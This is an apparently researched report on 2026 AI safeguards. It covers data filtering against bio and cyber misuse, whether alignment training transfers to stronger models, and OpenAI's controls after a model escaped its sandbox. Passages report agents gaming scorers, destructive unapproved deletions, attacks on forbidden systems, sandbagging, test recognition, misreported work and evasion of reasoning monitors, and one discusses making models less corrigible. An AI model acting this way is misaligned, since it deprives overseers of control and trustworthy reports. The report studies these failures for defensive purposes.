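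*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a closed model, on three new simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. Neither model completed the hardest network. In July, AISI and its American counterpart had found K3.1 Pro's predecessor, K3, well behind. In results published by NIST, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5.

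Moonshot is right that its model trails the closed frontier by some months, since Mythos 5 dates from June 2026. But Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block exploit-building. Judging by these tests, K3.1 Pro therefore gives everyone roughly the ability that Anthropic had thought too risky for general release. A rule that ties open releases to the closed frontier also allows more capable open models whenever that frontier advances, whether or not defenders have caught up.

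### Filtering from the start of training

Moonshot started from a model that could already build some exploits. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a more thorough approach, filtering the training data from the beginning. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data with most of the text related to biological threats removed.

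The filter began with a keyword search that flagged any document containing at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the main training data. In the strongest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document. In a milder version, they used a small text classifier during the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

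To avoid working with dangerous information, O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology. They left out questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

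The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biothreat-related text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, while earlier protections had failed within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid the main rival method, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of dangerous subjects. Many people fine-tune open models for innocent reasons and could remove a fragile safeguard by accident.

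In absolute terms, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is still a small obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two graphics processors for their runs, and a later estimate puts the cost of one such run below $100. They think an attacker would find good data harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included the relevant passage, and no combination of defences in the study withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

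*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes even the 10,000-step figure. It found that the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one could disappear or even reverse in short training runs on the same models.

### Whether filtering works on larger models

In experiments with small models, filtering training data becomes more effective as the model grows. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they filtered out individual words and word fragments, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole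 documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth.

This is encouraging for successors, but the largest of these models was smaller than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*. There is little evidence from bigger models, and it is less favourable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a finding that one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its Hugging Face download page, which makes it about 400 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models. However, Moonshot filtered data only in the later stages of training and did not test attempts to reverse the filtering.

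The subject may matter as much as the size. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn from only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Exploit-building probably falls in between, because it requires specialised knowledge but a good programmer can work out much of the rest.

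### Evo 2 and other biology models

Filtering should work better for specialised biology models, because they learn from DNA or protein sequences and cannot learn about an excluded virus from textbooks. Their developers usually publish the weights, and filtering has been their preferred safeguard. Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes from across the living world but left out those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. ESM3-open's developers removed a large set of viral proteins from the protein model's training data. This made the model much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but only slightly worse for other proteins.

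In a 2025 study, Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had excluded from its training data. This improved some of the model's abilities that have both beneficial and harmful uses. The study could not show how much of the ability lost to filtering had returned, because nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for a different model family in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They then tested how well each model could fill in missing parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations and identify parts that touch when the protein folds.

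Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, and the reduction grew with model size. Between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, the score for predicting viral mutations rose by 0.196 on a correlation scale. The filtered models gained only 0.071, or 36% as much, though that figure could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. Filtering thus cancelled almost two-thirds of the improvement, compared with about a sixth for Moonshot, although the scales differ. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models kept practically the whole gain.

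The difference probably arose because the protein models learned little about one viral family from data on the others. Filtering is much more effective when a model cannot learn the missing skill from the remaining data.

But the protection was cheap to reverse. Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost under $80 even for the largest model. The cost increased with size because larger models had more performance to recover, although they learned faster from each step. If the cost grew in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger would cost several thousand dollars, which many organisations could afford. These experiments measured prediction, not the ability to cause harm, and building a working weapon would take much more than a better score on viral proteins.

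### Managed access and the case for openness

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data that would restore the missing ability. Under managed access, a developer could run a biology model on its own servers and let only vetted researchers use it, much as OpenAI does with its less restricted cybersecurity models. The developer could then monitor use and update the safeguards, which it cannot do once the weights are open.

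Some researchers are working on a compromise, a training method that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model. The developer can cut that part out before a public release and offer the complete model only to trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar approach for hosted models, in which the developer trains the model on filtered data and gives it access to a database of sensitive knowledge only when a trusted user is asking.

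Data controls, which Bloomfield and colleagues proposed for pathogen data in 2026, would work at an earlier stage. The protein results support the idea, because a model that needs data on a particular viral family can't easily do without it. But most of the relevant protein data is already public and may have been copied, so controls can do more to restrict future laboratory measurements than existing sequences.

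Scientists have good reasons to want open models. Most laboratories could not afford to train a large model, but they can adapt an open-weight one to the organism or protein they study and keep unpublished or confidential data on their own computers. Biology models are small enough for many groups to run and modify, so an approval process could slow a lot of ordinary research. Filtering can also hinder research, since someone designing a vaccine may need the viral predictions that the developer removed.

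Openness also helps researchers find out whether safeguards work. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, which allowed Rosati and colleagues to test and dispute the claim that the safeguards were durable. Maiwald and colleagues, whose models could be more directly useful for designing pathogens, withheld the weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code. This makes misuse harder, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating the test on the same models.

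## Alignment training tried on one model and used on a stronger one

Most of the safeguards described so far protect against people who misuse a model. But a model can also misbehave when nobody has asked for anything harmful, for example by deleting files that the user wanted to keep or claiming to have finished work that it hasn't done. Developers try to prevent this with alignment training, which teaches the model to act as they and its users intend. According to *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), this training often begins, like refusal training, with examples to imitate. Some developers also teach the model written rules of conduct, the reasons behind the rules, or both.

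Developers need separate evidence that alignment training will work on a stronger model, because the model's greater ability may work against the training. Greater ability can help a model recognise a disguised jailbreak, but it can also help the model find loopholes in its instructions, recognise when it is being tested, or hide what it has done. Developers have to repeat alignment training for each new model, as they do with refusal training, so only the training's design and the evidence about it can carry over.

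### From small open models to larger ones

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether training methods developed on small models also work on larger ones. They studied ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants).

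AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 developed the methods. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open-weight model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent proposed a method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes, received scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. The score for each benchmark was

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

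A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmark scores using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by fixing only one form of the problem. They also disqualified methods that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then took one leading method for each failure and used it to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These larger models improved too. They also behaved better than the same models without this training in almost all tests with Petri, an automated auditor that tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. The Petri results are the more reliable evidence,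 because the researchers had used the unseen benchmark to choose the methods.

The methods therefore carried over, but only across a small difference in size. A model 4.7 times as large as the biggest of the small ones would have about 33 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers also now give new models a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements persist after it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* gives some reason to doubt that they would. In its experiments, further training restored a model's score on difficult science questions but eroded the behaviour that the researchers had just taught it.

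Chen and colleagues also had agents work directly on stronger models. In week-long searches on open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, the agents reduced all ten failures together. Claude Sonnet 5 then designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and gave the model an alignment score of 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

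The agents in these searches could measure every attempt on the stronger model, so the results don't show that methods transfer. They suggest that a developer may not always need methods to transfer. If failures show up in tests and it is safe to experiment on the new model, the developer can look for a new method for each model.

Chen and colleagues point out, however, that tests may miss a failure because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a benchmark for it. They suggest training a forecaster on past generations of models to predict the failures of one generation from what developers knew about the previous one. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) sets up a similar test, in which a language model uses information about how other models changed after training on a dataset to estimate the probability that a new model will pick up a particular fault from the same data.

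### A method that made little difference on a production model

An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, included a much larger jump, from a small open model to one of the company's commercial models. The researchers studied how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. This imitates a future in which people will have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

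The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. In the main task, the teacher judged which of two chatbot answers was better, and was often wrong. The student had to learn from these judgments and still outperform its teacher. The researchers measured success as

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ideal score − teacher's score)

The ideal score is what the same student gets after training on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ideal is 80%. A student that recovers 0.23 of the gap between them is right 64.6% of the time, and one that recovers 0.97 is right 79.4% of the time.

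Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks after some changes to its settings. Another worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The chosen method had recovered 0.78 of the gap, while another had recovered 0.97. The chosen method compares the teacher's judgments with the strong model's initial judgments, estimates where the teacher is probably wrong, and trains the student on the corrected judgments. It raised Sonnet 4's score by 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance.

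The method needs the strong model to have fairly clear opinions before training, and on Anthropic's production data those opinions were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect they drew the opinions out poorly, because they asked the model to pick A or B without letting it reason first. A better adaptation might have worked, but a developer who must redesign a method for each new model can't rely much on results from earlier models.

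Experimenting only on small models can also lead a developer to discard a method that would work on a stronger one. Wen and colleagues found that methods based on reinforcement learning, or on examples in the prompt, mostly failed on their small models because those models were not capable enough. The same methods might work on stronger models.

*Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to release small "analog" versions of their models, and argues that alignment research on these carries over to the full-sized models. A small model built to resemble a particular large one might well be a better guide to it than an unrelated open model. The result on Sonnet 4 is still a good reason to test each method on the full-sized model.

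AI agents used for this research can cheat or make mistakes. In the study by Wen and colleagues, agents used tricks that none of the researchers had predicted, including extracting correct answers from the scoring system. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, but none of those 39 produced a method they reported. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) focuses more on honest mistakes. Where good research is hard to tell from bad, agents could produce a convincing case for the next model's safety that contains a critical error, and developers would trust the model without good reason.

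### Comparing successive releases

Developers' own releases provide full-scale but less controlled evidence. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol by having both continue, from the same point, partly completed sessions from its staff's use of the models as programming agents. Another model simulated the software tools, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system.

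Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI never saw Sol take a level 4 action, meaning misbehaviour that is part of a broader plan.

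OpenAI suspects that the increase comes partly from Sol's greater persistence. If so, a trait that makes the model more useful also made it less aligned in this setting, because some of the obstacles it keeps trying to overcome are restrictions that it should respect. Yet Sol behaved better than GPT-5.5 in a similar simulation of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where it misrepresented how much work it had completed about 30% less often.

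In December 2026, Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test runs agents through 25 scenarios that can lead them to cheat on an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file another team was using. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google announced Flash on 2 September (Doshi and Popa, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, 2026), eleven weeks before Neon appeared. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%.

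Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Faisal gives a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. But the drop from 62.8% to 8.0% is far too large to be explained by chance, and it at least shows that newer models do not always cheat more.

But none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the alignment training. Google may have reused the same training on a model that responded to it better, or changed the training. The two Gemini models could also differ in size, data and training tasks. Even within the Gemini 4 family, Faisal reports rates from 8.0% to 19.5%. A model that recognises the scenarios as tests could also score well without behaving well elsewhere. For this reason, in their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested.

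OpenAI's comparison has the same problem. OpenAI had used extra cautionary prompts to stop earlier models from overwriting users' data, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead. Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding such overwrites, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. The new model, the new safeguard or both could have caused the drop.

To separate these effects, a developer would have to train the same successor twice, once with the old alignment training and once without it, and keep everything else the same. Moonshot made this kind of comparison when it trained one version of Kimi K3.1 Pro with security material removed and one with it left in.

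### The argument from models that could resist correction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that experiments on today's models can't show whether alignment training will work when it matters most. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training doesn't let developers choose a model's goals directly. They have to infer from tests whether the model has the goals they wanted.
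2. Developers can safely learn from a failure only while the model is too weak to stop them from correcting it.
3. A model that is strong enough to resist correction has options that its predecessors lacked, so tests on the predecessors never covered the situation it is in.
4. A model with the wrong goals may still behave well for as long as resistance would fail. Good behaviour in those conditions is therefore weak evidence of good goals.
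5. If a model resists successfully, its developers don't get a second attempt.

The training therefore has to work the first time it is used on a model more capable than any it was tested on, and this difference in capability can affect whether it works.

Premises 2 and 5 are hard to dispute for a model powerful enough to resist indefinitely. The main disagreement is over premise 3, especially how new the situation would be.

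The usual reply is that models gain the power to resist gradually. Long before a model could resist a company or a government, weaker models will get round restrictions, evade monitors and break out of isolated test systems, as an unreleased OpenAI model did in July 2026. Each failure lets developers improve their methods on a model only slightly weaker than the next one. Models with the wrong goals would also probably make clumsy attempts at deception before they could deceive well, which would weaken premise 4. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, similarly argued in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky that needing to succeed on the first critical attempt doesn't rule out learning from earlier experiments and failures.

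How reassuring this is depends on the size of the steps between models. The two studies of transfer fit the view that methods transfer better between similar models. Methods carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, but one made no clear difference when moved from a 4-billion-parameter model to Sonnet 4. The studies also differed in task and method, so this evidence is only suggestive. Progress that looks gradual over a year can still include a large jump between two models, and a developer may not notice it in time. OpenAI, for example, had underestimated its model before the July incident.

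Precedents also help only if developers can see them, and a model that behaves well in tests because it recognises that it is being tested gives them no failure to learn from. However small the steps between models are, one of them leads from the last model that developers can correct to the first that they can't. The reply gives good reason to expect that developers will know much more by then, which makes a failure at that step less likely, but they still couldn't recover from one.

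### Why experiments can't fully establish transfer

One clear failure would refute the claim that a training method always carries over to stronger models, but no number of successes can prove it, because the claim also covers models that don't exist yet.

A simple formula from probability theory, the rule of succession, shows how slowly confidence should grow. Suppose a method has worked on *n* successive models, and that at the start every possible failure rate seemed equally likely. The probability that it fails on the next model is then

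1 / (*n* + 2)

After ten successes, the estimated chance that the method fails on the next model is 1/12, or about 8%. Lowering it to 1% takes 98 successes, and no developer will have 98 generations of models to test. This estimate also assumes that the next model is similar to the earlier ones, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this holds for the first model able to resist correction. Understanding why a method works could justify more confidence than a count of successes, because it would help developers predict which changes in a model are likely to break the method.

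Developers could still make the experiments much more informative by testing transfer across a larger gap in capability. For example, OpenAI could ask researchers to develop the best alignment training they can using only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and then apply it unchanged to a 2026 model. If the newer model still broke out of test systems, developers would learn that a method can fail after two years of progress. Success would be far better evidence of transfer than the results on models a few times larger, though the next model would still be untested.

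### When old behaviour persists

Alignment training can also carry over when it shouldn't. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour companies choose for today's models will influence much more powerful ones, and may not suit them well. The companies don't intend their current rules to last. OpenAI writes its rules for models up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its constitution for Claude (a general description of how the model should behave) to change in important ways.

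Old behaviour may persist in part because companies train new models on some text written by old ones. Forethought, a research organisation, cites experiments in which a model trained on another model's text picked up that model's intentions, even after researchers had removed every example of it acting on them. People also write about Claude or ChatGPT online, and a later model may learn from those descriptions how it is supposed to act.

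Companies have their own reasons to keep the existing rules. Many teams have to agree on a new set, while billions of conversations have already exposed most of the problems with the old one. Customers also get used to a model's habits and build software that depends on them. If a program relies on the model to refuse obviously harmful requests, its owner may have to add a separate classifier before switching to a model that doesn't refuse. Public expectations can also keep behaviour from changing, which is sometimes useful. If people expect AI models to be politically impartial, they are more likely to notice and resist attempts by a company or government to change this.

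Forethought thinks specific, easily noticed habits are probably not hard to change, because a company can train against them, but it expects more trouble with general attitudes and goals. In recent releases, Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although OpenAI hadn't wanted it to, and refusals in biology weakened between generations at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies evidently find it difficult to keep some behaviour the same even when they try. General attitudes are harder to measure, so there is less evidence about them.

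Behaviour that carries over to a stronger model can still become outdated, as the coverage of Anthropic's early biology classifiers did. A model can reliably follow its rules in situations they weren't written for. Forethought gives the example of an agent that deals with people other than its user, such as customers or rival negotiators. Models currently treat these people inconsistently, and whatever behaviour becomes normal in the next few years may be hard to change once many agents negotiate with one another.

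Forethought therefore recommends that companies pay particular attention to the first rules they set for a new ability, and that they prepare alternatives by writing different rules, building training data for them and trying them on models used inside the company.

One of its candidates for such preparation is making models less corrigible, meaning less willing to let people correct them or shut them down. Forethought thinks the best future may need AI systems that act more independently in pursuit of what is good, and acknowledges that this view is disputed. Of the candidate changes, this one would also do the most harm if alignment training failed to transfer. If a company made a model less corrigible because its alignment training had worked on weaker models, and the training then failed, the company would have given up some of its ability to correct the mistake.

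## OpenAI's Astra and the safeguards on models inside the laboratory

If alignment training fails on a model that is still in development, the developer has to rely mainly on isolation and monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing with reduced safeguards got out of an isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public models had at the time and concluded that they would probably have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards in July but wasn't using them on the models it was testing.

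OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap, because it did not cover every training run or test in which a model used tools. The company had concentrated on the frontier models its staff used and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs. It considered these the riskiest workloads because they can combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

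Monitoring only the riskiest work saves computing power, but the developer has to know in advance which work is risky. OpenAI had underestimated the model involved in the July incident, so it could easily misjudge the risk of tests that used that model.

### The response in August

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume.

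Astra was not involved in the incident, but it gave OpenAI a second reason to tighten its controls. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI based this on tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also planned to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the Preparedness Framework required.

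On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety concerns. The pause was partial, since smaller runs continued, as did the Astra work that already met the new requirements. The 2025 framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, so the company could argue that the framework allowed work under the new controls. But OpenAI wrote those controls and decided whether they were adequate.

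Before starting the largest run, OpenAI wanted to check its safeguards and the model's behaviour in smaller runs. This precaution is sensible, but it has the same limitation as testing alignment methods on small models. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, before it had released Astra to the public.

Most of the changes extended safeguards that OpenAI already had:

| Safeguard | What changed | Extended or new |
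|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Stricter sandboxes for untrusted code; a single breach should no longer open a way to the internet or other internal networks | Extended |
| Monitoring | Required for many more training runs and tests, using a new system with several stages | Extended coverage, new system |
| Alignment training | Main techniques applied at more stages of reinforcement learning | Extended |
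| Protection of model files | Encryption and tighter access controls for Astra | Extended |
| Response to alerts | Staff expected to pause an activity if they can't quickly rule out a serious problem | New |
| Access for staff | Alignment tests that a model must pass, then a period of restricted use, before wider use as a coding agent | New |

The last change departs most from earlier practice because it treats giving a model to the company's own staff as a kind of release, with conditions the model must meet first.

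### Monitoring tied to capability

OpenAI's new rule requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the 7 August finding, OpenAI extended the requirement to everything Astra does with tools, including ordinary work for staff.

A rule of this kind automatically covers successors, so nobody has to decide that a particular test of a new model looks dangerous before monitoring the model. The rule also applies from Sol's level, well below the Critical threshold. This is useful because a model acquires an ability before anyone measures it, and Astra had presumably been highly capable for some time before the August tests.

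OpenAI still has to judge when a model in training has reached Sol's level, and it could get this wrong, as it did in July. If it expects a run to produce a model at that level, it could avoid the problem by monitoring the run from the start.

When the monitoring system detects worrying activity, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the activity appears to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Even if everyone met these targets, a model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system first detected a problem. An hour is short compared with the many hours Astra needed for its most difficult attacks in tests, but a model can delete or copy data in minutes.

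Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, but it adds a smaller percentage to a whole training run. If a hypothetical run uses 60% of its computing power on the model's attempts at tasks and 40% on updating its parameters, monitoring the attempts would add about 12% to the run's total (0.2 × 0.6). OpenAI says the computing power needed for monitoring varies substantially between workloads.

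### The evidence for the Critical rating

The strongest evidence for the final rating, on 1 September, came from laboratory tests on real software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that security experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it for safety, but were not allowed to offer ideas or guide its research. Astra built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took 12 more hours. Astra also built an attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

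Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that knowledge of old flaws inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded with another that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found two previously unknown flaws during it.

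Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.4, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since the Critical definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", OpenAI could probably have argued for keeping the rating at High. It chose Critical, the more cautious rating, which required stronger safeguards for both internal use and release.

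### Astra's public release

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days.

Much of the protection against misuse carried over from GPT-5.6. OpenAI kept the two-tier monitor and retrained the activation classifiers for the new model. It also improved the refusal training, which reversed the decline in refusal performance on biology between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On the most dangerous biology requests in OpenAI's tests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 5.7% for Sol to 0.2% for Astra. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

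The main new safeguard was a monitoring system that OpenAI had used internally and adapted to watch for misbehaviour by Astra when customers use it with tools. The system examines the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation if it detects a serious problem. In July, by contrast, OpenAI's internal tests had lacked safeguards that its public products already used.

The public version of the monitor runs alongside the model instead of approving each action in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For some requests from software developers, it can't connect the separate steps of a task or pause the work automatically. OpenAI also acknowledges that the monitor may miss misbehaviour altogether.

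On 22 September, OpenAI released two less capable models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High in cybersecurity, the same threshold as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, and gave them the same safeguards as those models. The new models themselves also refused more jailbreak attempts. On OpenAI's fixed cyber tests, GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also reused evidence. It did not run its Critical-level biology tests on GPT-6 Luna, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test of High ability. This is safer than the usual reuse of evidence, because the old results came from a model that appeared to be more capable than the new one.

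### What outside testers found

Four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden help while preserving Astra's abilities, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help build exploits, and added protections against them. The system card doesn't include a figure for how long the UK AI Security Institute would need to jailbreak Astra, so Astra can't be compared on this measure with GPT-5.6, which often took the institute a few hours.

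SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested whether the safeguards distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

Tests for misbehaviour gave more mixed results. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces an extremely hard security task and could cheat by attacking a nearby system that is off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its public safeguards, seriously attacked the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

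The UK AI Security Institute built a different simulation, in which a model working on a difficult security task appears to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access. Astra evidently follows clear prohibitions much more reliably than limits it has to infer. The result also shows why OpenAI's count of zero is weak evidence about other situations, as the company acknowledges.

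It is hard to know how Astra would behave outside a test. In the Institute's simulation, Astra often considered whether the environment was real, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and because Astra so often recognised the tests, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

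### Astra is harder to monitor

Astra also poses a problem for monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI tests how well models can control this text by giving them odd instructions, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning around 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra managed it 60.9% of the time. Astra can also do more without writing down any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, working this way, Astra can solve maths problems about 31 minutes long half the time, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

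In another test, OpenAI told the models to do badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all such cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, but fewer than 11% with Astra on questions about dangerous knowledge. A developer could therefore keep the same monitor, run it on everything the new model does, and still lose much of the protection it provided.

Monitors that also see the model's actions remain much more effective against openly destructive behaviour. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the forbidden system in its own test, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect because the actions look like honest mistakes. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

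OpenAI considers the model's alignment its main protection against misbehaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. It promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not state the limit, so outsiders can't tell when OpenAI has reached it.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), rates both models Critical in cybersecurity. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to advance AI research.

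In at least some tests, the new Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. On most alignment tests, the two new models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since tests become more misleading as models improve. At the least, an unchanged score is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model is better at recognising the test.

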